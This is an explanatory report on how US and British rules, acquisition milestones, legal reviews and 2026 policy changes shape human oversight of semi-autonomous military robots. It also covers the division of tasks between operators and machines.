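# Human oversight of semi-autonomous robots in military acquisition programmes

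## What are semi-autonomous military robots, and how are they bought?

Semi-autonomous military robots are aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels that do part of their work on their own while people control the rest, especially the weapons. Armed forces use them to scout, haul supplies, clear explosives and strike targets. Human oversight includes everything that lets a person direct, watch and overrule the machine, from the radio link and control screen to the number of operators on a shift and their training. Much of this is settled years before a soldier first uses the machine, during an acquisition programme, in which a defence ministry decides what it needs, pays companies to develop it, tests the result and puts it into service.

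For example, an armed ground vehicle might go ahead of an infantry platoon to look at a village road. An operator some way back marks a few points on a map, and the vehicle drives itself from one to the next, steering round craters. Its cameras sweep the buildings, and software draws a box around anything with the shape and heat of a person. The operator has to work out who that person is. If it is an enemy fighter, the operator aims the machine gun by hand and fires. The driving is almost fully automatic, the operator and the software share the searching, and identification and firing are manual. An engineer who works on the navigation might fairly call the vehicle autonomous, which a lawyer who works on the gun would dispute.

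Designers can also automate the weapon and leave the steering to people. On a warship, sailors steer the ship, while a defensive gun on deck can find an incoming missile and shoot at it by itself.

In teleoperation, a person continuously controls a machine from a distance. In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors the machine and intervenes while it carries out the task. The scout's operator supervises the driving and teleoperates the gun within the same minute, so the terms describe single functions better than whole machines.

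A machine with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. The difference is clearest when the radio link fails, because a weapon with a human in the loop then holds fire, while one with a human on the loop carries on unless its designers have given it a rule for that case.

### Driving and shooting

For a long time the hard part of a ground robot was the driving. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), written by an expert committee at the US Army's request, found no evidence that the machine perception of the day could take a vehicle across country at useful speed in combat. Robots could not reliably detect obstacles, especially holes and ditches. The committee sorted ground robots into four classes, from lowest to highest: teleoperated vehicles,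 semi-autonomous vehicles that go ahead of soldiers or follow them, vehicles that act autonomously on their own, and autonomous vehicles that work through a network. The classes are based on navigation, tactical behaviour and communications, so an unarmed supply carrier can count as semi-autonomous.

The technical judgements are now 24 years old, but people still grade robots by how well they get about, which misleads anyone who wants to know who controls the weapon. When a robot misjudges a ditch, the army usually loses only the robot, although a heavy one can also kill a bystander. Better navigation does not stop an armed robot that misidentifies a person from firing and killing someone its owners never meant to attack.

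Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan that no amount of data or computing power will replace human judgement in close combat on the ground. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The sky holds few objects and each stands out, but in a war-torn street a child crouching at the roadside could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window could be hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot.

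The essay's evidence is less one-sided than that. In August 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated to Ramos that the enemy was in one place. Ramos authorised fire, the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had made the judgement with training and plenty of information, and grants that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The incident is a good reason to decide about identification separately from movement, but it is weaker evidence that people identify targets better than machines do.

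### How the Pentagon sorts weapons

American policy classifies weapon systems by who selects the target, regardless of how they navigate. The definitions are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09 ("the Directive"), first issued in 2012. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still search for potential targets, track them, point them out, choose the moment to fire and steer itself to impact. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one whose engagements an operator can monitor and halt. The Directive classes it as autonomous, although readers often take it for an intermediate category.

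The "loop" terms come from academic debate and match the Pentagon's categories only loosely. According to the 2026 Just Security analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "in the loop" roughly corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" is closest to operator-supervised ones.

Some familiar machines show how the sorting works.

The Directive has no category for a remotely driven bomb-disposal robot because it does not apply to unarmed platforms, even if they drive themselves. If an army mounted a gun on the robot, the Directive would cover its autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, whether or not it was remotely controlled.

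A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous because it steers itself after launch but a person picked the target. Missiles whose seekers lock on only after launch are harder to classify, because nobody confirms what the seeker has found. The Department of Defense still counts these as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Human control here is a judgement made before firing, partly about what else might be in the area. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, was somewhat similar. According to Just Security, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their flight after losing the radio signal and detonate on their own.

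A ship's automatic close-in gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. An attacking missile or salvo may leave too little time for anyone to approve each shot, so the crew activates the gun, watches it and can stop it. Guns that defend crewed ships in this way against incoming objects are exempt from senior review, the approval by top officials that the department requires for most other autonomous weapons.

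A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives into it. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters this way since the early 1990s. Its operator chooses a region and a type of target, and the drone selects the particular radar. Under the Directive, a specific target group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a general class or type of target. Just Security therefore calls the Harpy arguably an autonomous weapon.

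The scheme is hard to apply to weapons that can work in more than one way. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. An Altius could fit both definitions, because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets and semi-autonomous if its owners *intend* it to engage only what an operator has selected. An outsider cannot see which setting is in use. There is similar uncertainty about the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that fighters used in Libya. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that it had attacked without operator control. Its maker disputes this and says that an operator carries out its precision strikes.

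A selected group of targets may no longer be a group when the weapons arrive. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The 2023 text doesn't specify whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one under the original order. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

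### The usual path of a large programme

If a setting can change a weapon's category, it matters who chose the setting and when. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, describes the standard process for large, purely military purchases. Three decision points, Milestones A, B and C, divide the process into phases. At each milestone, a single official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether the programme may continue.

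| Phase | Main work | Oversight choices that settle |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, before Milestone A | The service describes a need and compares ways to meet it | Whether a robot should do the job; first trade-offs over automation |
| Technology maturation, A to B | Companies build prototypes; officials validate the requirement; engineers draw up a preliminary design | Crew size; radio link |
| Engineering development, B to C | Engineers finish the design and write the software; developmental testing | Approval steps; control screens; training devices |
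| Production and deployment, after C | A small first batch; operational testing; full production; fielding | Tactics and procedures in the units |
| Operation and support | Units use the machine; software updates | New modes and settings, after retesting |

A validated requirement is a formally approved statement of the military need that a programme must meet. Validation takes place in the prototype phase, according to DAU's *Technology Maturity and Risk Reduction (TMRR) Phase*, so that prototype results can still change the requirement. Ground robots long lacked such requirements. In 2002 the National Research Council found that the Army's statements of need were inadequate to guide development, so engineers were promoting technology to soldiers who had not asked for it and doubted its value.

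At Milestone B, a programme enters engineering development, an expensive step by which it "commits to a product", according to DAU's *Engineering and Manufacturing Development (EMD) Phase*. Most testing in this phase is developmental, meaning that engineers check whether the design meets the contract and specifications. Operational testing is independent testing of a system by its intended users under realistic conditions. DAU's *Materiel Development Decision (MDD)* places it after the first production batch and before the decision on full production. So the most realistic trial of whether soldiers can supervise the machine takes place after production has begun. Testers make earlier assessments, some of them before Milestone B, but these typically rest on plans, documents, simulations and early test data.

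American weapon systems take 12 years on average to reach the troops, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, an audit published on 3 December 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. At that pace, a robot could enter service with a division of labour between human and machine chosen before its software existed. Faster routes are available for urgent needs and rapid prototyping, and an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* notes that rapid-prototyping programmes were exempt from the usual requirements process. The Department of Defense still applies its testing rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whatever the route.

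### What technology readiness levels measure

Before Milestone B, officials check whether the technologies a design depends on are mature, using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that began at NASA. At level 1, scientists have observed a basic principle. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, meaning conditions that resemble real use. At level 9, the technology has worked in actual missions. For the largest programmes, a formal assessment must confirm that the technologies have been demonstrated in a relevant environment.

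That assessment measures only maturity, not engineering or integration risk, as DAU points out. This is a big gap for a robot under human supervision. A target detector, a radio and a control screen can each reach level 6 separately. Once engineers join them, the video may arrive a second late, the box marking a moving man may trail behind him on the screen, and the operator may approve a shot at whoever has stepped into it. The National Research Council expected integration to be the greatest technical challenge in building useful ground robots, with much work remaining even after every technology had reached level 6. The scale also does not measure whether a tired operator can keep track of what the machine is doing.

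### Why late changes cost more

Crew size is the first decision that becomes hard to change. Suppose the requirement is for one soldier to operate four vehicles. The contractor then designs vehicles that need little attention and a screen that fits four camera feeds, and the Army plans its posts, training places and seats in the command vehicle to match. If trials later show that each robot needs two people, a software update cannot make up the shortage of soldiers. Crew numbers are guesses about future technology and can be badly wrong. The National Research Council warned in 2002 that, without progress in perception and tactical skills, each ground robot might need four or more people to operate and maintain it. It expected ratios near one to one only from 2025 onwards.

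Engineers set the radio link in the preliminary design, as part of the robot's architecture (its basic arrangement of parts and connections). A link built for map points and brief yes-or-no messages is light and hard to detect, but it cannot carry the steady, sharp video that a person needs to tell a rifle from a broom. Adding that video later may require a different antenna, more electrical power and cooling, and permission to use more of the radio spectrum, and each of those changes disturbs other parts of a finished design.

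The approval step is mostly software, and its design is settled during engineering development. According to DAU, that phase produces a map that assigns every task to a human, the system or both. The critical design review then sets the initial product baseline, the reference design against which the programme office controls all later changes.

In code, an approval step is a state in which the weapon waits for a person's approval. A programmer could remove it quickly, but the weapon may then need more testing. After initial operational testing, the Directive provides for extra tests of each new or revised operating state. A change in how the system can pass from one state to another, such as removing a step between "target found" and "fire", may require new operational tests of the whole system.

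Changes also become slower and more expensive as the programme proceeds. Contractors build training simulators in parallel with the machine, so a new control screen means a new simulator. Once officials have validated a large programme's requirement, a board reviews every change to that requirement, along with any major technical change that might add cost or delay. If the company developed the software as its own property, the government may lack the rights to alter it and have to pay the same company to do so.

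Programmes can keep some of these costs down with open architectures, which are designs with published interfaces that let engineers replace one part without rebuilding the rest. This makes it easier to replace a bad control screen, but also to remove oversight, because engineers can take out a modular approval step as easily as they can add one.

### Who decides

The programme manager and the programme office plan the work, award the contracts and make recommendations for the milestone decision authority to approve. The contractor designs the robot and runs the first tests. Government testers who watched those tests may accept the contractor's data instead of running their own. Each service also has an operational test organisation that evaluates systems independently of the programme office. Above them, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans of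 the largest programmes. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the Director's office has lost staff and that auditors found weapons were reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls.

GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) found that since 1990 the most expensive American weapons programmes have wasted billions of dollars while often failing to deliver anything usable. Congress receives GAO's audits, controls the money and can rewrite the process. Its defence act for fiscal 2026 created a faster requirements process and put programmes under a single portfolio acquisition executive, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary*. In a report on that year's defence spending bill, lawmakers added that "speed must be factored alongside cost, performance, lethality, and scalability",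 as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*. Senator Gallego (2026) also wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if a rapid update of the weapons policy shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

Commanders in the field act last, and the choices others have already made limit what they can do. US commanders must use these weapons in line with their design, testing, operator training and approval. A commander can order more caution than the design requires, for instance by requiring a person to approve every attack by a drone that can attack without approval. But a commander cannot add a video link in the field if the system's architecture doesn't include one.

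The Pentagon now wants to bring buyers and fighters closer together. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 would let portfolio executives move money and quickly adjust a system's features. A new requirements process followed on 15 January 2026, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reports that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command that is to "fuse procurement with operations", with a target date of 1 October 2027. If this works, an operator's complaint about a confusing approval screen could within weeks reach the people able to fix it. A portfolio executive could also decide, just as fast, that the approval step slows the weapon down, though the duty to retest would remain. In its December audit, GAO found the individual services reluctant to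 give portfolio managers full power to make such trade-offs.

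## What do the rules require of human judgment?

An American programme to build the armed scout must comply with the 2023 version of the Directive, which sets conditions for a weapon's design and testing and for who approves it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports often suggest that it does.

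The central rule is that the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This does not require manual control. The Congressional Research Service explains that the judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person can exercise it well in advance of the attack. For example, a commander might check that only enemy warships are in a stretch of open sea and then send a loitering drone there for an hour. The commander has exercised judgement over the use of force, even if nobody sees the ship before the drone hits it. A separate rule requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

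A weapon also has to complete each attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Suppose an operator sends a drone to attack a truck on a bridge and limits the attack to the bridge. If the truck has reached a market town by the time the drone arrives, the drone must get new instructions before attacking, or break off if the enemy is jamming its radio.

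Programmes must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The Directive's glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. This does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. The Directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it defines failure broadly, including human error and faulty interaction between person and machine. If an operator misreads a cluttered screen and approves a shot at a farmer, that counts as a failure of the weapon system, even if the operator is also to blame.

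The control screen is therefore part of the weapon's safety. It must be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by clearly showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The scout's operator should be able to tell at a glance whether the gun is under manual control. But the Directive does not limit how many machines one person may supervise or set a minimum time for a decision, so a screen could meet all these rules and still leave its operator four seconds to judge four camera feeds.

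Engineers must verify that the hardware and software meet their specifications and validate that they suit their purpose. Testers must then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and look for unplanned behaviour. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI on new data. The service that buys the weapon must certify the training of the people who will operate it.

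AI in a weapon must also meet the department's five ethical principles of 2020. One of them, governability, requires that people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. In an October audit by a congressional watchdog, officials said that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

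### Which weapons need senior review

The programme manager must next determine whether the weapon needs senior review. The Directive has a flow chart for this with four questions, and a yes to any of them keeps the weapon on the ordinary acquisition path.

One question is whether the weapon is intended only for semi-autonomous use or falls under an earlier approval. The scout clearly qualifies as semi-autonomous because its operator aims and fires the gun. If the Army added a mode in which the gun selected and shot enemy fighters by itself whenever the radio link failed, the scout would count as autonomous. The Directive treats a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous, even if crews seldom use the autonomous one.

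The manager could try to avoid senior review by using the defensive exemptions for operator-supervised weapons. One covers weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers. Another covers weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both apply only to materiel targets, meaning equipment. The scout's gun could therefore shoot down drones diving at the scout without that review, as long as an operator can watch it and stop it, but the exemptions would not allow it to select soldiers running towards the scout as targets.

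The exemption for protecting uncrewed machines is surprisingly broad. It doesn't require the attack to be sudden or overwhelming, even though no crew is in danger and losing the machine while a person decides would be less serious than losing a crewed one.

The last question covers weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as a device that stalls a truck's engine electronically.

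The manager cannot assume that an exemption applies. The Pentagon's purchasing rules are supposed to require a written record of the decision before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of policy, legal, testing and military officials can advise on doubtful cases. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption.

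### Two approvals and a waiver

If every answer is no, the weapon needs approval twice, from three officials each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
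| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations show that the weapon, screens, training and tactics make it possible |
| Limits and risks | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area; design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | A monitoring regime is ready to catch changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
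| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

In the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B. Engineers have a preliminary design by then, so the crew size and radio link are largely settled before the three officials first rule on the weapon. The officials can still refuse it, but changing the design would be expensive. The second approval is based on much better evidence, but the programme may already have built its first production batch by then.

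Fielding a weapon means making it available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. The definition includes prototypes, so an army that sends a handful of experimental robots to a real front line is fielding them. If a new version of an approved weapon differs so much in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures that it falls outside what the officials approved, it has to go through both reviews again.

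In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The standard of human judgement, the testing rules and the separate duty to carry out a legal review still apply under a waiver, but three senior people from different parts of the department no longer have to check all of this and agree. Since the fiscal 2026 defence act, the defence secretary has had to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

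### What changed from 2012

The department kept the core of the 2012 Directive. It attributed the update to advances in technology, a different security environment and changes in its own structure, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, had said in 2022 that the fundamental approach remained sound (Breaking Defense, 2023). The new version created the working group and added the AI principles, which did not exist in 2012. An official quoted in Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) expected AI to play a growing part in weapons, though not in every autonomous weapon.

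Some less conspicuous edits matter more for oversight. The 2012 exemption for defensive weapons covered only places and platforms with people in them, and the 2023 version added uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The 2012 version also required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, if communications failed, they would not select and attack targets that a person had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits this requirement. A weapon meant to choose its own targets when communications fail still counts as autonomous and needs review, so the change is smaller than it looks. But engineers no longer have an explicit instruction to guard against this behaviour when communications fail, which is when a robot is most likely to be operating unsupervised.

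The definition of an unintended engagement widened between 2012 and 2023. The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covered force that damaged people or objects the human operators had not meant to target. The 2023 definition covers force used *against* people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. A shot fired at the wrong car would now count even if it missed, as it should, because a later shot might hit.

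### When the formation scatters

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A good test is Just Security's example of a drone swarm that arrives after the chosen tank formation has scattered, then searches for the individual tanks. The swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if a person has still selected the targets, but it is autonomous if the drones are now selecting them.

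The operator can reasonably be said to have selected the tanks, because a tank is still the one the operator chose even if it drives into a wood. The Directive also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to search for, identify and track potential targets, which may be all that the drones are doing.

A drone may struggle to recognise members of the group. If the drones or another sensor have tracked each tank since the operator chose the group, the drones can attack those tanks. But if nobody has watched the formation for 20 minutes, a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away in any direction, somewhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. A drone that finds a tank in that circle can identify the model from its shape, but usually cannot tell whether it was in the formation. In effect it is searching for a type of tank within an area, and under the Directive a model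 of tank is not a specific target group. It might attack a tank from another unit whose crew is surrendering, or one from its own side. Both armies in Ukraine, for example, use the Soviet-designed T-72.

On the best reading, a person has selected the targets only while something, such as continuous tracking, reliably connects each tank to that person's original choice. Once the tracking fails, the drones are selecting from vehicles that fit a description.

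Terrain could sometimes make tracking unnecessary. If the tanks scattered inside a closed desert valley, and the operator has checked that it contains no other vehicles, any tank the drones find there is almost certainly one of the chosen ones. The Directive accepts similar reasoning for missiles that lock on after launch. The reasoning becomes less reliable as time passes, and with each additional road into the valley, because other vehicles are more likely to have entered.

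Just Security is stricter, saying that the scattering arguably breaks the chain of human judgement even if the drones stay within their assigned search area. It adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be legally responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of armed conflict.

The rule on time and area helps only if the commander sets tight limits. A commander who allows the swarm an hour and 300 square kilometres leaves it free to hunt. A cautious programme manager could have the drones break off or ask for instructions whenever they lose track of the group. That would make the swarm less useful against any enemy who has learned to scatter, so the military customer may well want the hunting mode. If so, the manager should submit the swarm for senior review.

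### Is the standard too vague?

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, criticises the Pentagon's standard as vague. The Directive never defines an appropriate level of judgement, which makes the standard hard to test. Testers can measure whether operators spot a wrong target within eight seconds, but they cannot establish that eight seconds meets the standard until someone sets a pass mark.

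American officials reply that the vagueness is deliberate. A 2018 US white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Just Security traces the same argument to an American statement at the United Nations in 2016.

The reply is right that one level of human judgment cannot fit all weapons. A ship's close-in gun needs to fire without waiting for approval, but giving the scout's machine gun the same freedom in a village would be reckless. The Pentagon could still set different levels for different kinds of weapon and surroundings. For example, it could specify what an operator must be able to see before a robot fires at a person in a town.

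Senior reviews could establish how much human judgment is required case by case, as court rulings do, but outsiders would have little chance of learning what they established. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Congress is better placed to find out, because the Pentagon must send the congressional defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of such weapons until the end of 2029.

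### British rules and legal reviews

Britain's policy is similarly flexible. Its Ministry of Defence stated in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), turns the ministry's principles for military AI into instructions for the people who build and use it. It also sets no single level of human control for all systems.

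The British and American rules differ more in what they cover. The American Directive covers autonomy in weapons, whether or not they use AI, while the British JSP 936 covers AI throughout the armed forces, including outside weapons. An automatic gun that follows simple fixed rules could fall under the Directive but not JSP 936. Software that sorts intelligence reports would fall under JSP 936 but not the Directive, even if its output later helps somebody choose a target.

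Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States do not have to publish the results. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. But its own rules require legal reviews, and under the Directive these reviews cover modifications as well as new purchases.

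Such a legal review is narrower than the standard of human judgement. Lawyers might find the tank-hunting swarm lawful over an empty desert but unlawful beside a busy road, and attach conditions to its use. They would examine the quality of supervision mainly where poor supervision could lead to unlawful attacks. A robot could therefore pass a sound legal review even if it tires out its operators.

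The Pentagon is also pressing officials to approve some weapons faster. Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reports that a memo Hegseth issued in November 2026 instructs officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. Completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the same task force. Some of the delays and denials that officials must report will turn out to be justified.

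### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump ordered a new version of the Directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it and requires annual reviews after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which is to adopt AI faster while requiring systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. The memorandum doesn't set a level of human judgement or require the Pentagon to keep the existing standard.

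The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December 2026, no revision of the 2023 version was publicly known. The defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons, so the committees could learn of a revision before the public does. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues.

Another part of the memorandum limits what AI suppliers can do once troops depend on their systems. The government must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade such a system, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from a supplier switching off a drone's software in the middle of a battle. But it also means that a company that discovers a dangerous fault in its target recognition must persuade officials to act, because it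 cannot shut the system down itself. The operator can still switch the system off.

As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had clashed in February 2026 over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely see the contract rule as a response to the legal battle between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

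A revised Directive could also deal with software that picks targets before anyone launches a weapon. For example, a program might combine sensor feeds and give an officer a ranked list of 50 targets, and the officer might fire a homing missile at the first. The missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, but the program did most of the selecting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such a chain of software as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the ranked list under the rules on testing and screens, which seems sensible if officers mostly accept the first entry. The Pentagon would also have to decide how to distinguish weapons from ordinary office software.

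### The defence bill in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to write the standard into law. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the clauses largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

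The draft bill specifies some of the requirements for human judgement. People must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or terminate its action, and a fail-safe must allow manual control. Operators must receive adequate monitoring data. The weapon must record its target selection data and logic, which would let investigators reconstruct why a drone attacked one tank and not another. The bill would also put the Directive's review process into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

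These requirements are easier to test than the word "appropriate", because an inspector can check whether a weapon has a stop command or keeps a log. But they don't establish how much time or information an operator needs. They may also be hard to apply to a drone designed to fight beyond radio contact, where nobody can supervise it or take manual control.

Under the draft, Congress would expand the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, making the Director responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the Director's funding by two-thirds.

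On 8 December 2026 the House and the Senate each released a version of the defence bill, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The committee's clauses will bind the Pentagon only if the final law includes them.

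## Which tasks go to the machine and which to the operator?

Neither the Directive nor the Senate committee's draft bill specifies which parts of the armed scout's work to automate, so its engineers have to decide. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a widely used framework. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Engineers can automate each stage to a different level.

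The levels for choosing an action form a ten-step scale. At step 1 the person does everything. At step 4 the computer suggests one option, at step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At step 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to anyone.

The scout's driving and its gun come out very differently:

| Stage | Driving | Gun |
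|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Automatic: sensors scan the ground ahead | Mostly automatic: cameras sweep the buildings, and the operator can point and zoom them |
| Analysing it | Automatic: software marks craters and walls | Shared: software draws boxes around human shapes, and the operator works out who they are |
| Choosing an action | Shared: the operator sets map points, and software picks the path between them | Manual: the operator decides whether to shoot |
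| Carrying it out | Automatic: software steers and brakes | Manual: the operator aims and fires |

Suppose the Army wants to automate the gun further. It could automate the last stage, so that the operator marks an enemy fighter and approves the shot, and a motor aims and fires. Or it could automate more of the analysis, so that each box carries a label such as "fighter, 87%". Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and the label would probably change it more than the motor would, although the motor sounds more alarming because a machine pulls the trigger. If a motor fires the gun, the operator still has to look at the man and decide who he is, and steadier aim may spare a bystander. An operator who is given labels still pulls the trigger, but may start reading the label instead of looking at the man.

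Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested whether software should only provide analysis or also recommend an action. In each of 120 simulated missions, 142 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. In half the missions the software recommended one of them, and it was right 82.5% of the time. The students chose correctly in 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without, so people and software together did better than either alone. With a recommendation, the students were also about a second faster, but very slightly worse at noticing errors in the software's displayed calculations.

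These students had all the relevant numbers. Nobody has such numbers when deciding whether a person in a doorway is a target, so the result is better evidence for letting software recommend routes than for letting it recommend targets.

### Four ways to command a robot

The operator's workload also depends on how the operator gives orders.

| Method | Operator's attention | Radio link | Typical failure |
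|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | Continuous | Steady video with little delay | The picture freezes and the vehicle hits something |
| Waypoints (points on a map) | In bursts, to set the route and sort out problems | Short messages, and pictures when needed | The map is out of date and the vehicle gets stuck |
| Following a leader | Little, but the leader must drive with the robot in mind | Almost none if the robot's sensors can see the leader | The robot loses the leader in dust or follows the wrong vehicle |
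| Assigning a task | Little until something goes wrong | Short messages | The robot does what the order said and not what the operator meant |

When an operator drives by joystick, delay matters as much as picture quality. At 20 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers almost three metres in half a second, so with a half-second delay the operator always sees the vehicle almost three metres behind its actual position. Video good enough to drive by takes roughly a million bits per second or more, while a route of 20 waypoints fits into a few thousand bits, sent once.

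In 2002 the National Research Council found that most robot controls of the day, including joysticks and touch screens, were demanding to use. Better controls can help operators work faster. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people steered a simulated drone swarm either with a hand-held transmitter or by moving their upper bodies. They finished 19.4% faster with body control, though it took more physical effort. The experiment found no difference in accuracy, but with only 14 people it could easily have missed a modest one.

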